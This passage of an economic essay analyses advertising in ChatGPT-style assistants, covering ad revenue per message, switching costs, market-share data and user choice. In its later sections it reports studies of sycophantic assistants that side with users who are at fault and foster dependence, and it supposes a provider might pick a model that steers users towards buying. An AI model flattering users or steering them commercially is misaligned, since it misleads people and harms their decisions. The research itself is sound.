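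Some evidence suggests that chat ads aren't aimed only at people who have already decided what to buy. The web-analytics firm Similarweb estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carry an ad, according to Asianet Newsable. Similarweb also found that 83% of the queries that triggered ads would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad. That comparison leaves out Google's ordinary text ads, so it exaggerates the gap between ChatGPT and search. Still, many of these ads apparently reach people who are working on a problem and haven't yet asked for a product. PYMNTS describes commercial intent in a chat as developing gradually over several exchanges.

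This gives the provider some reason to welcome a longer conversation if it is heading towards a purchase. For example, someone who asks why their back hurts after cycling may be asking about saddles six messages later. Six messages about a poem would give the provider much less to sell to advertisers.

Charging advertisers by the view makes ChatGPT more like a feed, because at $25 per thousand views, each additional answer with an ad under it earns 2.5 cents even if the user ignores the ad. According to Rijo, the largest publicly known account paid $1.72 a click. At that price, charging by the click earns as much as charging by the view when about 1.5% of views lead to a click. When judging an assistant with ads, it helps to know how much of its income comes from each method, because that share can change without any visible change to the product.

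The European Commission also classified ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a social media platform when it designated it a very large service under the Digital Services Act in August, Mint reports. Under the designation, OpenAI must still identify and reduce risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

### What intent-based ads reward instead

A company that sells advertisers access to likely buyers benefits when people ask more commercial questions. Its assistant can encourage those questions without giving false answers. If someone asks how to stop a door from squeaking, the assistant could suggest rubbing candle wax on the hinge or buying a can of lubricant. Both work, but only the lubricant creates a natural place for an ad. Similarly, after answering a question about damp walls, the assistant could offer to explain ventilation or to compare dehumidifiers, and the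 comparison steers the person towards buying something.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, and it may well keep advertisers out of the process entirely. But the company also chooses between versions of its models. If one version recommended more products and brought in more money, a team that watched revenue would have a reason to prefer it, even if nobody had trained it to sell. Brady and Finkel made the same argument about engagement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model this way.

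In December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. This measure counts future income for less than present income. At a discount of 10% a year, $100 expected next year counts as about $91 today. Brockman gave the example that if the same spending could attract more users in one region or more expected revenue in another, the company should choose the revenue.

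The new measure could help or harm users. It gives OpenAI less reason to seek visits that earn nothing, and a reason to protect trust that will bring in money later. But it also makes commercial questions worth more to the company than ordinary ones, which counting weekly users did not do.

OpenAI lets people on the free plan choose whether to see ads, so an outsider could test whether ads steer the answers. The tester would set up some free accounts with ads and some without, turn off memory and personalization, and ask both the same questions. The questions should have good answers that cost nothing, like the one about the hinge. Raters who don't know which kind of account produced an answer would count how many answers recommend buying something. Reliably telling a rate of 20% from one of 25% would take about 1,100 answers from each kind of account.

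That test would miss any steering that affected both kinds of account equally, for instance if OpenAI had chosen a more commercial model for everyone. To catch it, the tester would have to repeat the questions over months and see whether the assistant recommended buying things more often. Even then, an increase might only mean the assistant had got better at finding useful products.

### Telling the assistant more

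Intent-based ads also reward providers when users disclose more about what they want. "Which tent should I buy for two adults and a toddler, for Scotland in October, under £200?" is worth more to an advertiser than "Which tent should I buy?", because the advertiser can tell whether it has anything suitable. The extra detail also gets the user a better answer, so it is hard to object when an assistant asks about their budget.

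The provider's interests differ from the user's when the provider can use personal details later to choose ads. OpenAI matches ads to past chats as well as the current one, so a remark about a new baby in March can help determine which ad the user sees in June. Its ban on ads near sensitive topics governs where ads appear, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its published terms whether a conversation about insomnia could influence the ads beside a later one about bedroom furniture. Users can turn off the use of past chats for ads.

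Feeds have long inferred people's interests from what they click, but an assistant can ask directly, and people often volunteer their plans, worries and finances because they want advice. This gives the provider a reason to make people comfortable confiding in the assistant. The warm manner that lengthened conversations in Li and colleagues' experiment might also encourage people to confide, though the experiment did not measure disclosure. People could be worse off as a result even if they spend no more time than they intended.

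### Ads in an assistant that acts by itself

OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, make it harder to keep answers separate from ads, because they offer suggestions unprompted and, in the United States, can buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company is focusing on the product before it considers ads in dots. OpenAI also told Digiday that it does not use information from a user's dot to target ads.

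If that changes, brands might have to compete for a place among the agent's recommendations, because the user may never search for anything. Someone who sees a sponsored card below an answer can ignore it and read the answer. When an agent picks and orders a birthday present, the user may have no separate answer to compare with the ad. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst, told Digiday that OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad it shows to an agent. She expects such ads to start appearing in 2027.

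Ordinary chat already presents a similar difficulty. A search page lists competing links side by side, while a chatbot "speaks with one voice", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* puts it, so it is more important to separate a recommendation from a promotion in chat.

### Whether ads pay for the answers

The earlier comparison of computing costs left open whether a provider earns enough from an extra message to want it. A first estimate divides the ad run rate of August 2026 by the roughly 2.5 billion messages a day that people sent to ChatGPT in mid-2025:

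$1,000,000,000 ÷ (2,500,000,000 × 365) ≈ $0.0011

So ads earned about a tenth of a cent per message. The estimate is rough because the two figures are more than a year apart. ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users to more than a billion in that time. If messages grew at the same rate, the estimate falls to about 0.08 cents. With November's $2 billion run rate and 1.2 billion users, it rises to about 0.13 cents.

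The average also includes messages that could not have carried an ad, such as those from Plus subscribers, from children and from countries where ads had only just arrived. If 26% of all answers had carried an ad, each ad would have earned about 0.42 cents. At the published price of $25 per thousand views, an ad should earn 2.5 cents, about six times as much. So either far fewer than 26% of all answers carried ads, or most ads earned much less than the published price. Both are likely, because ads started late in many countries and advertisers shifted to paying by the click.

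At the list prices given earlier, average ad income would cover about five short exchanges with GPT-6 Luna, but only a quarter of one with GPT-6 Sol and less than a tenth of one with chat-latest. OpenAI's costs may be lower than these prices.

*Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that Rijo describes, compares revenue and cost per user rather than per message. Advertising brings in about $1 a year for each free user, while computing that user's answers costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40.

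At present, ads give OpenAI little reason to build habits among free users. Keeping an average free user for another year brings in $1 and costs $5, so it makes sense only if that user might subscribe or bring in more ad income later. If ad income rose to $40 and the cost stayed at $5, OpenAI would make $35 a year on that user. It would then have a strong reason to bring people back often, since each visit is another chance for them to ask a commercial question. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect. If the average free user cost 50 cents a year, $1 of ad income would make them profitable.

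Individual messages vary widely around these averages. One ad click at $1.72 pays for about 400 short exchanges with Sol, so a provider can lose money on ads overall and still profit from a user choosing a mattress.

### What a click is worth to a shop

Advertisers will keep paying only if the ads bring in sales. Grips Intelligence, a market-intelligence company, gave Kaiser and Schulze sales data from online shops free of charge. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad produced $0.89 in revenue on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad.

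They then calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give the same return as a Google click. If the price is proportional to the revenue, this implies that a Google click costs about $0.72 and brings in $3.40 of sales for each dollar spent. The account that paid OpenAI $1.72 a click, more than six times the $0.26, would get back about 52 cents in sales for each dollar, before paying for the goods.

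The result is a serious warning for OpenAI's forecasts, but I have some reservations. The paper is a first version under review, and one account's price may not be typical. Revenue per visit may also undervalue ads that reach people early, because someone who clicks on an ad while working out whether they need a dehumidifier may buy one a week later by going directly to the shop.

Advertisers' own reports conflict. Asianet Newsable relays an example that OpenAI chose, an online retailer whose ads brought in three times what they cost over 28 days. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, around the same time, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. The number of advertisers still rose from 60,000 to 100,000 in two weeks in October, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026).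 Many of them may be trying the ads out, and some will leave if the returns are as low as Kaiser and Schulze found.

People who arrive from AI services in general also seem to be good customers. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to American shops from AI services were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, according to Adobe figures in Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Adobe benefits from findings like these because it sells a product that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers. It also compared all AI referrals with all other traffic, whereas Kaiser and Schulze compared ads with ads.

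Together, the two results suggest that a link in the assistant's answer may be worth more to a shop than the ad below it. That would make the answer the most valuable space OpenAI could sell. Rijo notes that putting ads there is the obvious way to raise the value of a click, but that it could also make people trust ChatGPT less. The low return on today's ads is therefore only partly reassuring, because it limits how much OpenAI can earn from the present design but also increases the pressure to change it.

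### How users have reacted so far

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It did not publish the measures. People may also ignore an ad they dislike rather than dismiss it.

Kaiser and Schulze looked for a reaction in a more independent way. They tracked visits to 1,898 shop websites through the unpaid links that ChatGPT sometimes includes in its answers, over 60 weeks from June 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI introduced ads at different times in different countries, so the researchers could compare countries that already had ads with the European Union, which had none during those weeks. They also compared ChatGPT visits with unpaid Google visits within the same shop, country and type of device, so that a sale or national holiday that raised both would cancel out.

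In a hypothetical case, a shop gets 100 ChatGPT visits a week from Australia and 100 from the European Union before the ads reach Australia. Some months afterwards, it gets 120 a week from Australia and 129 from the European Union, while visits from Google have not changed. Australian visits are 7% lower than if they had grown as fast as European ones.

The study estimates that unpaid visits to shops fell by 6% to 8% after ads arrived. People who still came bought at the same rate as before. Ads may have put some people off asking ChatGPT about shopping, in which case OpenAI would lose users. Or some people may just have clicked the ad instead of the unpaid link, in which case shops would be paying for visits they used to get for free. Counts of visits to shops can't show which explanation is right, and they don't cover people who use ChatGPT for other purposes.

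### When it pays to hold an ad back

A provider that worries about losing users has a reason to leave some ads out. Suppose an ad earns *b*, showing it raises the chance that the user leaves by *d*, and a user who stays is worth *V* in future income. The provider gains from the ad only when:

*b* > *d* × *V*

The right-hand side is the cutoff that an ad's revenue must exceed. If a user is worth $40 and an ad drives away one user in 10,000, the cutoff is 0.4 cents, so an ad that earns 2.5 cents is worth showing. If good ad-free rivals make users more willing to leave, and the same ad drives away one in 1,000, the cutoff rises to 4 cents and the provider should leave the ad out. In a 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues, the provider likewise shows an ad only above a cutoff, and competition raises that cutoff.

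The source of income also affects how much a provider will spend on better answers. In the invented cases below, an improvement costs 50 cents per user and raises the chance of keeping each user by one percentage point:

| Funding | Value of a kept user | Gain from the improvement | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $100 | $1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Ads, with a one in four chance of subscribing | $55 | $0.55 | +$0.05 |
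| Ads alone | $40 | $0.40 | −$0.10 |

Here the provider would improve the product for subscribers and, just barely, for free users who might subscribe, but not for people who will only see ads. This order depends on the values in the second column and would reverse if ads earned more than subscriptions, as they might for wealthy users who shop a lot.

In Ji, Xu and Feng's 2026 model of a provider that offers several plans, ads widen access but lower the quality of the middle plans. Access widens because ads can cover the cost of serving people who won't pay. The middle plans get worse for a reason common in other markets, where sellers often limit the quality of a cheaper version so that it doesn't draw buyers away from the expensive one. ChatGPT Go, which charges a fee and still carries ads, is the plan to check for this second effect.

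They also find that ads may raise a provider's total income as computing gets cheaper. If each free user brings in $3 a year from ads and costs $5 in computing, the provider loses $2 per user. If the computing cost falls to $1, it earns $2 per user, or $2 billion a year from a billion users. The provider would then want more free users and might raise their message limits, which would remove one of the few checks on heavy use.

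The cutoff rule protects users only if they notice that a product has become worse and can bring themselves to leave. If a provider makes stopping harder, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, fewer people leave over any given ad, so *d* falls and ads that were not worth showing become profitable. The resulting extra use earns money directly when advertisers pay for views, but when they pay for clicks, it does so only if the provider can also steer the conversation towards something to buy.

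## Measure how easily users can switch

Someone who gives up ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini the same question a minute later and usually get a comparable answer, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses the place where their cousins post photos and their running club arranges its Sunday route. By this argument, a chat assistant provider that wastes its users' time will lose them, so it has to serve them well whatever its costs or source of income.

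### Friends, moving costs and second accounts

A product has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. The number of possible connections on a social network grows roughly with the square of its membership, since *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and not exponentially, as Goldstein and Salib describe it. Assistants have weak network effects because people rarely meet each other inside them. Researchers can measure network effects by checking whether people use a product more after their friends join and less after their friends leave.

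A switching cost is what a user loses in money, effort, stored data or habit by moving to a rival. It determines how much waste a provider can get away with. Suppose moving takes *S* minutes, the present assistant wastes *w* more minutes a month than its rival, and the user expects to stay with the rival for *t* months. Moving saves time only when:

*w* × *t* > *S*

If switching to another assistant takes two hours and the user looks a year ahead, the provider can waste up to ten minutes of the user's time each month before leaving becomes worthwhile. Researchers can estimate the effort of switching, *S*, by timing people as they switch or by finding out how large a discount would persuade them to switch.

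Surveys and panels usually measure multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, as the share of people who used at least two in a given period. Someone who already has a second assistant installed can ask it the next question without transferring anything. But the share can mislead, because a person who sends 95 messages to ChatGPT and five to Gemini counts the same as one who sends 50 to each.

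### How many people use several assistants

In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, 80.4% of the 281 people who answered the question about models said their organization used more than one, and 38.4% said it used four or more. Using more than one model was most common in technology (91.2%) and least common in manufacturing (68.8%).

The survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list in spring 2025, and only 0.5% of recipients took part. People who join such a list and answer a survey about AI are probably more eager than most to try new tools. An organization can also use four models while each employee uses only one, for example if its lawyers use Microsoft's Copilot and its programmers use Claude. Only 47.4% of those who answered a separate question said their organization used more than one cloud-computing provider. That figure may be a better guide to a market where customers have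 already stored a lot of data with their supplier.

Among individuals, EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT and Google users, so nearly all of them have another place to look things up. The figure doesn't show how many also use Claude or Gemini, which matters more for tasks a search engine can't do, such as writing a letter or code. For any one assistant, the most useful number would be the share of its regular users' requests that go to rivals.

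### A falling share without departures

Similarweb estimates visits to assistants' websites from a panel of users, data from partners and internet providers, web crawlers and direct measurements, as Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* explains. The shares below come from Xataka, Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026):

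| Share of web visits | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | – |
| October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 18.2% | About 2% |
| April 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | Nearly 8% |
| September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

ChatGPT's monthly web visits rose from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September, according to Infobae, even though its share fell by more than 30 points in under two years. Visits to Gemini and Claude grew faster, so the drop in share doesn't imply a mass departure from ChatGPT.

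A chat assistant's share of visits can fall without any of its users leaving. Suppose 100 people each visit ChatGPT once a day, giving it 100% of visits. If 50 of them also start visiting Gemini once a day and nobody visits ChatGPT less, ChatGPT's share drops to 67%. If instead 100 new people each start visiting Gemini once a day, it drops to 50%. To count switches, researchers have to track which assistants the same people use over months.

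The answer also depends on what the analyst counts. 9to5Mac (2026) reports Apptopia's estimates for American apps, in which ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Grok's share grew from 1.6% to 15.2% over the same period, according to Fortune (2026). But the marketing agency Graphite counted website and app sessions worldwide and put ChatGPT's share at 81.4% for July to September 2026, followed by Claude at 6.8% and Gemini at 5%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

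Graphite also worked from Similarweb's data, so the gap comes mostly from the apps. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September. That is more than ten times the number of web visits. If an app session roughly equals a web visit, the shares in the table cover only about a tenth of ChatGPT's use. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT has kept its share better in the app than on the web because people on the web can change assistants without installing anything.

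Some people do leave chat assistants. Perplexity's web visits peaked around October 2025 and fell in most months up to May 2026, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's app also had the smallest share of monthly users opening it on a given day, while ChatGPT's had the largest.

Retention measures lasting switches better than market share does. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%. Some of those who stay may still use ChatGPT as much as before. More than half still leave within six months, which is some evidence that leaving is easy.

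### The Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, users had an unusual reason to switch assistants. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February. The next day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

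Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. These are the changes from the day before in the United States:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Removals, 28 February | +295% | – |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
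| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% and then another 25%, so some new users were committed enough to pay.

Nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, but without Friday's number, we can't tell whether that was a large part of its audience. People who delete the app can also keep their accounts and use the website. ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but Lee reports that they were down only 2% from the previous week, while visits to its American website were down 17%. Lee dates the earlier figures in these weekly comparisons to Monday 23 February and the later ones to a Sunday, so an ordinary weekend lull could have affected both results.

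Claude's daily users in the United States grew by about 27% over the three days, including a 12% rise on the Friday. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio held in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a percent of its users to Claude, even if every new Claude user had left ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was back in first place in the American app store later in March, 9to5Mac reports. Chart position depends heavily on recent downloads, so Claude's loss of first place doesn't mean that its new users had left. Claude kept growing. Comscore's chatbot rankings for March show it up 130.1% since February, according to PPC Land (2026), and Similarweb found that visits to Claude's website roughly doubled in each of the two months after February.

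The dispute explains only part of Claude's rise. Claude's app had already climbed from 131st place on 30 January to the top 20 for most of February, according to Digiday. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month, promoting Claude as free of ads just as OpenAI was introducing them. The data suggest that many people tried Claude that spring and a fair number stayed, but do not show that ChatGPT permanently lost many users.

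The people who deleted ChatGPT were objecting to a widely reported decision. Users have a much less obvious reason to leave an assistant that takes five messages to answer a question it could have answered in two. So the episode is good evidence that people can switch quickly, but only weak evidence that they will switch when an assistant wastes their time.

### What a user leaves behind

An assistant becomes harder to replace as people use it. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur list what business customers build up around a model even when the model itself is interchangeable, including memory, past conversations, uploaded documents and custom workflows. Personal accounts accumulate many of the same things.

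Memory here means notes about the user that the assistant can draw on in new conversations. Lee mentions that Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing memory into Claude when the Pentagon dispute broke out. Importing these notes doesn't bring over the old conversations. The notes might include the fact that someone is a vegetarian who teaches chemistry, but the details of a lesson plan from March may exist only in the old conversation.

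Users can check how much an import carries over by listing 20 things the old assistant knows and uses, running the import, and asking the new assistant questions that depend on each one. If it gets 16 right, retyping the other four may take a few minutes. Users can also pick three old conversations they still need and see whether the new assistant can find and continue them. They should check that they can delete the notes from the old service, since an import leaves a copy there.

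Habits are harder to transfer to another assistant. Narayanan and Kapur point out that people learn skills specific to one company's product and may lose the ability to do the work unaided. Losing that ability makes someone dependent on assistants in general but doesn't stop them from switching to another. According to Similarweb, average monthly visits to AI websites between June 2025 and May 2026 were 70% higher than a year earlier, while the number of visitors was 57% higher, or about 8% more visits per visitor. Similarweb interprets this as habit formation, though the tools may also have become useful for more things.

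Attachment to a particular model can also make switching harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company brought the old model back. People who missed GPT-4o's manner couldn't get it by moving to Claude or Gemini. The protests show that attachment can hold people even when they would lose no money or data by switching, and that users can influence a company by complaining as well as by leaving. But these users were demanding a familiar personality, which may or may not have been the one that served them best.

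Connected accounts add more work. A user who has linked an assistant to their email, calendar and files has to repeat the permissions elsewhere and check that scheduled jobs still run. In these invented cases, the figures are minutes spent on moving:

| What the user has to replace | Occasional user | User with a connected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts and preferences | 5 | 30 |
| Old conversations and files | 0 | 60 |
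| Links to other accounts | 0 | 30 |
| Habits and shortcuts | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 15 | 240 |

Over a year, switching is worthwhile for the occasional user if the assistant wastes more than 1.25 minutes a month, and for the user with the agent if it wastes more than 20. Both will probably tolerate more than that, because people put off even small chores, as the gym members did who paid for months after their last visit. The argument from easy switching is therefore strongest for casual questions and weakest for the personal agents that companies are now promoting.

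### Assistants that people never chose

Google can offer Gemini to people already using its search engine, Android phones or office software, and Similarweb credits this distribution for much of Gemini's growth. Between June 2025 and May 2026, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 23 points. Claude, which people mostly have to seek out, gained only about seven points, and Gemini gained most of the rest.

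Much of the apparent switching may have little to do with dissatisfaction. Gemini's visits began to climb sharply in September 2025, when Google was building it more deeply into search. Infobae notes that the growth also coincided with the release of Gemini 3 late that year, so a better model may have helped.

People who come across an assistant by default may not use it much. Graphite's estimates imply roughly 3.8 billion Gemini sessions in September 2026, or about five for each of the app's 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. The same calculation for ChatGPT, using its 1.2 billion weekly users, gives about 50. The comparison is rough because it mixes weekly and monthly users, and Graphite may have missed Gemini sessions inside other Google products.

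Meta AI appears inside apps that billions of people already use. Its number of app users worldwide grew almost as fast as Claude's, according to Similarweb. Copilot had only 1.5% of web visits in September, but this excludes people who use it in Windows and Office. Similarweb also reports that Google's automatic AI summaries have continued to spread, while growth has levelled off for its conversational AI Mode, which people have to choose. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google decides how often the summaries appear.

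At work, the employer often decides which assistant people use. Narayanan and Kapur observe that if a company already pays for Microsoft's office software, the assistant included with it appears to cost nothing extra. A separate subscription has to be worth its full price. An employee who finds the included assistant slow may not have permission to put company documents into another one.

To measure how easily users can change a default assistant, a tester could take a new phone or work laptop and count the steps needed to make a rival open by button or voice instead. It also matters whether the rival can read the calendar and set an alarm, because a user who loses those functions by switching loses some of what made the first assistant useful.

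### Whether companies will make leaving harder

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to build switching costs deliberately, because they have little prospect of lasting profit in the present market. If two companies can each produce the same answer for half a cent, one that charges a cent will lose customers to one that charges 0.9 cents, and the price will keep falling towards half a cent. They calculate that with a 5% profit margin, the industry would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to recover its expected investment within five years. The upper figure is a quarter of the world's present economic output.

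Narayanan and Kapur think the companies will try to keep customers from switching by selling products and services built around their models. A company might offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, or sell an agent that learns how an entire office works. They compare such an agent to an employee the office can't fire because it would lose much of its knowledge.

Their argument rests on economic theory and the history of railways, telecoms and business software, and they acknowledge several obstacles to lock-in. Companies often keep their most important data in other suppliers' systems, experienced buyers will demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and OpenAI's store for customized chatbots failed to lock people in. But consumers have no purchasing department to negotiate for them, which may make them easier to lock in than the businesses the essay describes,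 although their accounts are also simpler to move.

Goldstein and Salib are more reassuring about the models themselves. They argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, because rivals can catch up with a leading model within months at a small fraction of the cost. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 after a training run that cost about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the research that made the run possible, but they reply that others can now repeat the run cheaply.

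They also doubt that having more users will give one company an unbeatable model. Models now improve largely by practising on problems with checkable answers, and extra user data brings diminishing returns. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. Because people want different things from an assistant, some may pay for two.

Their case is convincing within its scope, but they deliberately leave out what happens when one company owns several layers of the industry, such as the model and the office software around it. Data can also keep users from leaving without improving the model for everyone. Ten years of one person's notes would make an assistant more useful only to that person, which is a switching cost rather than a network effect. The market for models could therefore stay competitive while the products built on them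 become hard to leave.

### Feeds had competition too

Social media users have always been able to leave one network for another. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube exist alongside Facebook, and that MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived. Many people have several feeds on their phones and can move between them in seconds, so multi-homing (using several competing services) doesn't distinguish assistants from feeds as clearly as the argument suggests.

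Friends are less of a reason to stay on a social media feed than they used to be, since people spend only a small part of their time on Facebook and Instagram looking at friends' posts. Someone who switches from TikTok to YouTube may lose few contacts and mainly has to wait for the new recommendations to match their tastes.

Competition also didn't stop these companies from pursuing users' time. After TikTok became popular, Instagram introduced Reels, its own short-video feed, in 2020, and YouTube followed with Shorts. When people can easily switch between three such feeds, each company gains by keeping them on its own. Companies lost users for running a dull feed at least as much as for running a harmful one.

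Assistants could compete in the same way, even if rivals also make it riskier to fill a product with ads. Suppose someone has two assistants on their phone. One settles questions in three messages, and the other takes six but is warmer and more flattering. The user can easily switch between them, but whether that protects them depends on which one they open the next day.

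## Check whether users who can switch choose the more useful assistant

The argument from easy switching holds only if people who are free to choose pick the assistant that serves them better. If they prefer the one that flatters them, easy switching makes matters worse. Suppose a flattering rival wins over 1% of a franker assistant's users each month when switching is a nuisance, and 10% when it takes one tap. After a year, the franker assistant has 89% of its users left if switching is a nuisance, but only 28% if it is easy. Easy switching therefore gives its provider a much stronger reason to start flattering people too.

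People's choices depend partly on how much they can see when they choose. Let *U* be the extra benefit someone gets from the more useful assistant, *F* the extra pleasure they get from the more flattering one, and *k* the share of the extra benefit that they notice before deciding which to open next. They choose the more useful assistant when:

*k* × *U* > *F*

If *U* is 3 and *F* is 1, users need to notice more than a third of the benefit to choose the more useful assistant. When someone pastes a formula into a spreadsheet, they see at once whether it works, so *k* is close to 1. But someone who asks whether to stop speaking to their sister may not learn for a year whether the advice was good, and may never learn what different advice would have done.

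### Thirty decisions with and without flattery

The broadest evidence for the assumption comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to put into shares, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with a baseline assistant that imitated products like ChatGPT, or chat with a more sycophantic version. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

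The two versions differed by one instruction, which told the more sycophantic one to "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." On average, 62% of the points raised by even the baseline supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Even so, talking to the baseline drew together the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap between them was 0.22 standard deviations, or about 21%, smaller than it was without a chat. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

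Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline assistant's flattery mattered less than the points it raised that people had overlooked. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. For matters of taste, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since a generous person who becomes less generous after the chat may not have made a better decision. The size of the effect also depends on three yes-or-no tasks, in which any added randomness tends to narrow the gap between the two groups. When the researchers used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

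After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one in a future task. The researchers acted on that choice for one participant in a hundred, so it had some consequence. They had also randomly varied the underlying model, which shows how much flattery mattered compared with a better model:

| Effect on participants' ratings | More sycophantic version instead of baseline | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
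|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The 1.5-point fall is significant only at the 10% level, and about 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again overall. But the margin of error runs from roughly three points lower to no difference, which makes a preference for more flattery unlikely. People also chose sensibly when to ask for help, wanting a chat more often for complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less often for moral ones.

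These results support the argument from switching, though nobody in the experiment could choose an assistant that flattered them less than the baseline did. The researchers suggest that existing products may already offer about as much validation as people like. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's leaning, though less strongly than the more sycophantic version did, and this tendency showed no clear upward trend after 2024. If people like the present level best, competition would discourage companies from reducing flattery as well as from increasing it.

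### Advice about a quarrel

How much harm the present level does may depend on the subject. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at personal conflicts. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

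They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of live chat with an assistant that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

In the live experiment, people who had talked to the approving assistant rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

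That conclusion goes further than their comparison allows. According to a preprint under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the approving assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. Many people, including those who would most like frank advice, would rather return to an adviser who approves of them than to one instructed to condemn them. The researchers did not include a neutral assistant because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured stated willingness to return, not actual visits, and had no independent judgment of who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right.

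Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to testing free choice. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots in random order, for three turns each, and then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. One chatbot agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

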